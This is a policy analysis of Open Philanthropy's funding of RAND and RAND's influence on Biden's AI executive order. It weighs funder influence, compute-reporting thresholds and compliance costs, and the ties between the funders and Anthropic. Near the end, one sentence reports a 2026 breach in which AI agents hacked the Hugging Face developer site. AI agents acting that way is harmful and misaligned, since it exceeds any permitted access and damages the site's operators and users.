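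The most useful comparison would be with the budget of the team that advised on the order, but no public figure for it seems to exist. The nearest guide is the $6 million gift of August 2024 to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a conference biography, lists Alstott as the centre's founding director. As a rough estimate, RAND's 2023 expenses of $427 million, divided by its total staff of about 1,950 around 2020, come to about $219,000 per employee. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 27 people for a year, which could easily be most of a new centre's staff.

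The August 2024 gift cannot have affected the order, which President Biden had signed ten months earlier. The April 2023 gift matters most for the order, and part of it went into a research fund. RAND has not said how much of the fund went to Alstott's work, or who would have paid for that work otherwise. So Open Philanthropy probably gave RAND's AI experts more reach before October 2023, but outsiders cannot tell how much more.

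Donations remain important to this work, and RAND says that much of the research at its present Center on AI, Security, and Technology is "independently initiated and supported by donors". Other donors besides Open Philanthropy also supported RAND's expansion. RAND (2024) announced that a fundraising campaign had raised more than $466 million and that during the campaign it had set up a Global and Emerging Risks division and 18 new centres, institutes and chairs. Open Philanthropy's gifts up to August 2024 equal about 9 per cent of that sum. RAND's list of funders for 2025 also includes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long financed work on AI risk, and Longview, which advises donors on similar causes. An estimate of how far RAND's AI work depends on people with this outlook would have to include their money too.

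### Research on funders and policy advice

The closest large study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), concerns companies. It matched donations from the charitable foundations of large American corporations with comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. A company and a nonprofit were 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had given to the nonprofit in the previous year. The study controlled for each pair's usual tendency to comment on the same rules, so a long-standing overlap of interests cannot explain the result.

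They also compared the texts. Nonprofits that had recently received a company's money wrote comments more similar to the company's than other nonprofits did, and the similarity was greatest in the year after a donation. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment.

Bertrand and colleagues consider two explanations. Nonprofits may be selling their comments, or companies may be paying for nonprofits that already agree with them to speak up. The second explanation would require companies to target their donations very precisely, because the same nonprofit's comments resembled the donor's more closely after a gift than at other times. The researchers argue that regulators can be misled even if the second explanation is right, because they treat the nonprofit's decision to comment as independent when the donor made it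 possible.

The study should make anyone less willing to accept a grantee's assurance that money has no effect, but it is weaker evidence about RAND. A company may give to many nonprofits while a particular rule is under discussion, whereas Open Philanthropy had backed one man since 2019 on subjects he had worked on for much longer. Prior agreement is therefore a more plausible explanation here than for a typical corporate grantee. Open Philanthropy also published its grants, so an official who thought to look could find the connection without tax records. But the study compared public comments, and RAND gave the advice that matters most to this dispute in private.

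In *No such thing as a free donation*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks, including RAND, and interviewed people about how it affected work on nuclear weapons. They found that 58 per cent took money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems and 91 per cent from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Donors rarely pressed analysts to change a conclusion. Self-censorship was more common, but the largest effect was what they call "perspective filtering", where funders decide which questions and experts get support, so some views become prominent and others hardly appear.

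That fits what is known about RAND and Open Philanthropy quite well. But practically every think tank in the study's sample took such money, so the researchers had no unfunded group to compare them with, and the evidence that funding had an effect comes from the interviews. They also looked only at funders who benefit from existing nuclear policy and left those who want to change it for later work. Open Philanthropy wanted policy to change, so its money might tempt an analyst to exaggerate a danger or propose something drastic, whereas a defence contractor's might encourage caution.

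Their argument also applies to RAND's largest clients. If analysts avoid offending whoever pays them, most people at RAND have far more reason to worry about the Pentagon than about a foundation that supplies 3 or 4 per cent of revenue. A researcher in a centre that depends on gifts could have more reason to worry about the foundation.

The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, raises the same concerns about self-censorship and filtering. It wants Congress to require nonprofits that try to influence policy to name corporate, US government and foreign government donors who give more than $10,000. As worded, the proposal would not require them to name Open Philanthropy, because it was a private American foundation.

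### What would have happened without the gifts

RAND was not alone in wanting tight control of advanced AI in 2023. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to license developers, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley also favoured licensing. So did the think tank researcher Paul Scharre, though Open Philanthropy had funded his work. These proposals were for licensing rather than compute reporting, but a government can't license large training runs unless it knows who is carrying them out, so people who wanted licences had good reason to welcome reporting as a first step.

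In the autumn of 2023 Matsakis described two groups that were probably too new to have shaped the order. The co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself, which suggests that this kind of advocacy could find funding outside Open Philanthropy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had begun publishing research only weeks earlier, was funded by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy. An official who counted the institute as a separate source of advice would therefore have been partly mistaken.

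The White House already saw compute as something it could control. In October 2022, six months before the first RAND gift, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nevo pointed out to VentureBeat that the executive order's provisions on securing model weights were already in voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House months before RAND published its report on the subject. He said that neither he nor his centre had known about the order, although their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it that did not concern security. His defence is convincing for model weights, but it does not cover the reporting of computing clusters, which was not in those commitments and which Matheny and Alstott had both publicly proposed.

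The White House's own wishes were not entirely independent of Open Philanthropy either. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny had brought in Ben Buchanan, one of the White House's AI advisers, from CSET. Whether the money changed the advice therefore depends on how much of the foundation's spending we imagine removing. If we remove only the gifts to RAND, Matheny and Alstott would still have been there with the same opinions and the same former colleagues in government. The order would probably still have required reports on the largest models, but it might have had a different threshold or no rule on clusters. If we remove all of the foundation's grants since 2019, there might have been no CSET for Buchanan to come from, and it is much harder to guess what the White House would have asked for.

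### Records that would settle the question

Several kinds of record would help, and they would answer different questions:

- **RAND's drafts and emails to the White House**, set beside successive versions of the order, would show which words RAND supplied and which of them officials kept.
- **The gift agreements, and Matheny's correspondence with the foundation before April 2023**, would show whether anyone discussed policy goals or offered the donor a look at drafts. They are the best test of whether the money altered RAND's conclusions.
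- **Dated versions of Alstott's proposal** would show whether he changed it once a gift was in prospect.
- **RAND's internal accounts** would show whose salaries the gifts paid and how quickly the AI team grew.
- **Applications to Matheny's research fund**, including those he turned down, would show whether researchers who doubted the danger had a fair chance of support.
- **Visitor logs and calendars** would show who met whom, but not what they said, and they would miss most emails and calls.

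Senator Cruz asked RAND for some of this in a September 2024 letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, but he did not ask for the gift agreements or RAND's correspondence with Open Philanthropy. Full answers would therefore have revealed much about RAND's communications with the government but very little about what Open Philanthropy told RAND.

The public can file freedom of information requests with the Commerce Department, which may hold drafts of the order, but not with RAND, which is a private organisation. But agencies can withhold records of internal deliberation. The public can begin requesting the Biden White House's files in January 2030 under the Presidential Records Act, though some confidential advice may stay closed for longer. RAND and Coefficient Giving could publish the gift agreements at any time.

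## Did the rules favour companies tied to the funder?

RAND's advice could have helped companies with ties to Open Philanthropy's people even if the foundation's money did not change that advice. Senator Cruz made roughly this charge in his letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. He wrote that Executive Order 14110 would "protect powerful and established AI companies", and gave Anthropic and OpenAI as examples.

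### The ties in 2023 and since

| Tie | Dates | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | 2017 | A past gift, which bought no shares |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on OpenAI's board | 2017 to 2021 | Ended |
| Dustin Moskovitz's share in Anthropic's $124 million funding round | 2021 | Moved to his charity in 2025 |
| Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI governance and policy, on Anthropic's board | Until 2024 | Ended |
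| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Throughout | Continues; Karnofsky now works at Anthropic |
| Jason Matheny, RAND's president, on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | September to December 2023 | Ended |

When President Biden signed the order in October 2023, the foundation's formal ties to OpenAI had mostly ended. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and that Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. Altman's investment gave him a reason to care about Asana's success, but it did not give Moskovitz a share in OpenAI.

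The ties to Anthropic were current and much closer. The foundation's main donor had invested in the company, a foundation officer held one of the company's four board seats, and the president of one of the foundation's large grantees was a trustee.

Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. But a director owes duties to a company whether or not he owns shares in it, and Muehlhauser's work at Open Philanthropy was on AI policy, the field in which RAND was advising the government. Matheny's seat on the trust was a weaker source of conflict. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the seat and considered him "financially disinterested".

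Karnofsky's family tie has had less attention than Moskovitz's investment but was probably the more serious conflict. In 2023 he was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy. His wife was a co-founder of Anthropic, and her shares could make their household very rich. Her brother Dario, the company's chief executive, was Karnofsky's former roommate. Forbes later estimated each co-founder's holding at about 1.8 per cent, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* That is nearly $7 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, though all seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Karnofsky was not a federal official, but if he had been, the criminal conflict-of-interest law would have treated his wife's shares as his own. Critics have offered no evidence that he took part in the gifts to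 RAND or in its advice on the order.

Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had since hired him. He then led the revision of its safety policy that the company announced a year later.

### What became of Moskovitz's stake

Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go "back into our philanthropic work". In 2025 he transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The Washington Examiner put the stake's reported value at roughly $500 million.

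The $500 million press estimate of the charity's stake is now badly out of date. Anthropic closed its first day of trading, on 19 November 2026, worth about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, and the price has swung widely since. Investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. If the estimate rested on one of those valuations, and the charity has sold nothing, the stake would have been worth about $14 billion or $5 billion, respectively, at that first close. New shares that Anthropic issued in the meantime would lower both numbers. These calculations rely on a press estimate and do not establish what the charity holds today.

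The transfer largely answers the suspicion that Moskovitz would enrich himself. The charity still has an interest, because it can give away more if Anthropic's shares rise. Coefficient Giving expects to distribute about $2 billion in 2026, so even the low estimate would cover more than two years of grants at that rate. The transfer also came too late to matter for the order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Moskovitz's promise was the only safeguard for nearly all of the time the order was in force, and perhaps all of it.

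### Who gains from a rule on powerful models

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley AI researcher, argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University thought the same of any limit on who may do risky AI work. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for companies that already had vast resources, and would help start-ups and independent researchers because they would be exempt.

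Raji and Levine were mostly thinking of different competitors. If complying with a rule costs every covered company the same amount, a company with a fiftieth of OpenAI's revenue spends fifty times as large a share of its revenue on compliance. This is Raji's case, and it applies to a challenger that has to train a model as large as the leaders' to compete with them. Levine's case is a company below the threshold, which pays nothing.

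Raji's argument holds only if much of the regulatory burden is fixed, the burden is large enough to affect whether a challenger enters the market, and the challenger has to cross the threshold. A licence could easily meet the second condition even if the paperwork were cheap, because approval can be slow. A delay of several months hurts a company with no product on sale far more than one that can keep selling last year's model.

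Levine's argument depends on smaller companies staying below the threshold and being able to compete with less computing power. There is some evidence that they can compete. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of the time. It used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the order's threshold. An American start-up that had done the same would not have had to report the model. But large companies can also use the techniques that let a small company do more with its chips, so exempt companies might still not keep up.

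The exchange appeared before Biden signed the order. Raji was talking about licensing, which the order did not impose. Levine's reply also covered reporting requirements. People who later quoted the exchange against section 4.2 were applying an argument about licensing to a reporting rule.

### The reach and cost of the reporting duty

No model publicly known in October 2023 had reached the order's main threshold of 10^26 training operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25, and Google's Gemini Ultra, announced that December, at about 5 × 10^25. However, the reporting requirement also covered planned training, and some developers had reported by January 2024. The White House did not name them.

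When the Commerce Department proposed permanent rules in September 2024, it estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and described these companies as well resourced. That fits Levine's account of who would bear the cost.

The number was so small because training runs were so expensive. An H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10^26 operations take some 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a low rental price for 2023, the run would cost about $139 million, more than Anthropic's first funding round. Employing five people full time on the reports, at $300,000 each, would add $1.5 million a year, about 1 per cent of the cost of that run. That is a generous estimate for a quarterly form about tests the company had chosen to run and security it already had.

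A cost of that size is unlikely to keep out a company that can afford the training run, or to hold back OpenAI or Anthropic. So this reporting requirement gives little support to either Raji's fear or Levine's claim that it would give small companies an advantage. The more serious burden was probably having to tell officials about unreleased models and how their weights were protected. Any company might dislike that, but there is no obvious reason a newcomer would mind it more than an incumbent.

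xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is a useful test because it was just the sort of challenger that Raji's argument concerns. In 2024 it raised $6 billion in one round and built a cluster of about 100,000 H100s, right around the order's threshold for clusters. Its Grok 3 model, which appeared in February 2025, is thought to have taken several times 10^26 operations, and much of that training must have happened while the order was in force. If the duty was a barrier to entry, it did not stop the most conspicuous entrant. A company with Musk behind it is admittedly not a typical start-up.

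#### A fixed number in a growing field

Levine's argument would have weakened over time if nobody had raised the threshold. The computing power used to train the largest models had been roughly quadrupling each year. At that rate, a company using a tenth of the leader's computing power for its largest training run would reach the leader's current level in about 20 months. The gap between Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and the threshold was only about eight months of such growth.

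The run also gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, the $139 million run costs about $48 million three years later. A threshold that at first covers only a few very large companies therefore later covers medium-sized ones, for which a fixed cost matters more, and by then the models it covers are well behind the frontier. The Commerce Department could have raised the threshold but had not done so when the order ended.

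Someone who saw reporting as a first step towards licensing had reason to oppose even a rule that cost little to comply with. But that is an objection to licensing, which Congress would have had to pass a later law to require.

#### Other ways the companies might have gained

Politico raised the possibility that talk of catastrophe kept other subjects off the agenda, including some that leading AI companies would rather avoid. Raji's list of neglected harms included threats to copyright, and a company facing copyright claims over its training data might well prefer to discuss bioweapons with senators. The order gives this argument limited support. Its drafters did not ignore present harms, since it had separate parts on civil rights, workers and privacy, but those parts mostly instructed federal agencies, while the firmest new duties on AI developers were in section 4.2. It is very hard to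 say what Congress would have done about copyright without the talk of extinction.

Rules on model weights could have favoured companies that keep their models closed, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, over those that publish them, as Meta did. Section 4.2 called for developers to report how they protected their weights but did not forbid publishing them. The order also commissioned a study of models with openly available weights, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring these models but not restricting them for the time being.

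Two smaller rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed model weights with VentureBeat in January 2024. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said his company protected its weights because losing them would be a business risk, and that he did not think language models threatened human existence. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs said his company kept its weights as a trade secret, but he doubted that weights were the main thing bad actors needed. Both disliked the fears about AI, and Shoham complained of "less grounded fear-mongering". But since both companies already guarded their weights, a duty to describe that protection would have added little to their work, even if their models had been large enough for it to apply.

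### What the companies asked for, and the question of motive

RAND's experts proposed licensing, which at least one of Anthropic's founders publicly opposed. This is evidence against the claim that their advice served the funder's commercial interests. Jack Clark tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing regimes because licensing "looks like picking winners", which is close to Raji's own objection. His opposition also makes it less likely that Matheny was lobbying for the company when, as Politico reported, he recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Matheny joined Anthropic's trust in September 2023.

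Altman, by contrast, urged senators in May 2023 to require licences for the most capable models. He also said the rules should not slow down small start-ups or open-source developers, which was roughly Levine's position. Critics suspected he wanted protection from competitors. He may have, but Moskovitz's foundation had no shares in OpenAI, so it would not have profited. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and he told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

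The positions known from 2023 are the reverse of what we would expect from a simple profit motive. A founder of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, opposed licensing, while the chief executive of the company without his money favoured it. But the founder's view comes from a tweet, which doesn't show what Anthropic's lobbyists said in private, and Anthropic declined to comment on the record to Politico about its policy goals. A company can also publicly oppose a rule that it would be happy to live with.

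The timing also makes a financial motive less likely. Open Philanthropy made its OpenAI grant in 2017 and launched CSET in 2019 because it was worried about AI, and Anthropic was founded only in 2021. Moskovitz said that he invested in the company for the same reason he gave money away, to address "safety and security issues". His explanation is self-serving, but it fits the order of events better than the theory that he funded years of AI risk research to help an investment he had not yet made.

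A funder could also favour a company out of conviction rather than for profit, and the evidence does not exclude this. Someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people, and that one company is building it more carefully than the rest, may sincerely want that company to do well. Anthropic's spokesperson described the company's aim in such terms, telling Nolan that it wants to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". A donor who agreed might support rules that suited Anthropic without considering his returns, and giving his shares to charity would not change his view. Levine's denial that "pecuniary interests" motivated the foundation was probably true, but it does not address this kind of favour.

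### Appearances

The case against the foundation is stronger on appearances than on motive or effect. An official reading RAND's advice on frontier models in October 2023 would have had good reason to want to know that RAND's president was an Anthropic trustee and that an officer of one of RAND's donors sat on Anthropic's board. Both facts were public, but the official would have had to put them together. RAND could have attached a short note about them to whatever it sent the White House, but it has not said that it did.

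Most of the ties in the table have since ended, but a new one is forming in the other direction. Transformer estimates that at Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, the founders' pledges alone would come to $37.8 billion, nearly four times Moskovitz's estimated wealth. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money, along with OpenAI's foundation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He is right about ownership, but a grantmaker that hopes to advise Anthropic's shareholders has a reason not to annoy them, and that reason was much weaker in 2023.

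Some activists think this already affects its grants. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She is a disappointed applicant, and a funder might turn down a protest group for many other reasons. Transformer, which reported her accusation, disclosed that it gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Her complaint is still a sign of how much the criticism has changed since 2023, when critics accused the foundation of exaggerating the danger. A policy that pleases the safety movement may no longer please Anthropic. Several prominent people in AI safety broke with the company in the weeks before the share sale, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day itself. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former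 OpenAI researcher, who said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

The earlier questions about advisers also apply to the newer funding. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety organisation it had helped start. In July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse a breach in which AI agents had hacked the developer site Hugging Face. A funder with a charitable interest in one AI company may therefore be paying for the outside experts who examine that company's main competitor. OpenAI chose Redwood freely, and the funding does not make Redwood's work unsound.

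Anthropic has tried to address the problem internally by separating control from profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust on which Matheny once sat can elect a majority of the board, and the special shares that give it this power carry no economic rights. The trustees have more power than they did when he served, so a think tank president who joined now would have a more serious conflict of interest than he did, even without owning shares. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, goes further and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It told Transformer that it had turned down other donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". RAND and Coefficient Giving could adopt a similar rule for work that bears on the regulation of those companies, although Coefficient Giving would have to give up a great deal of money.
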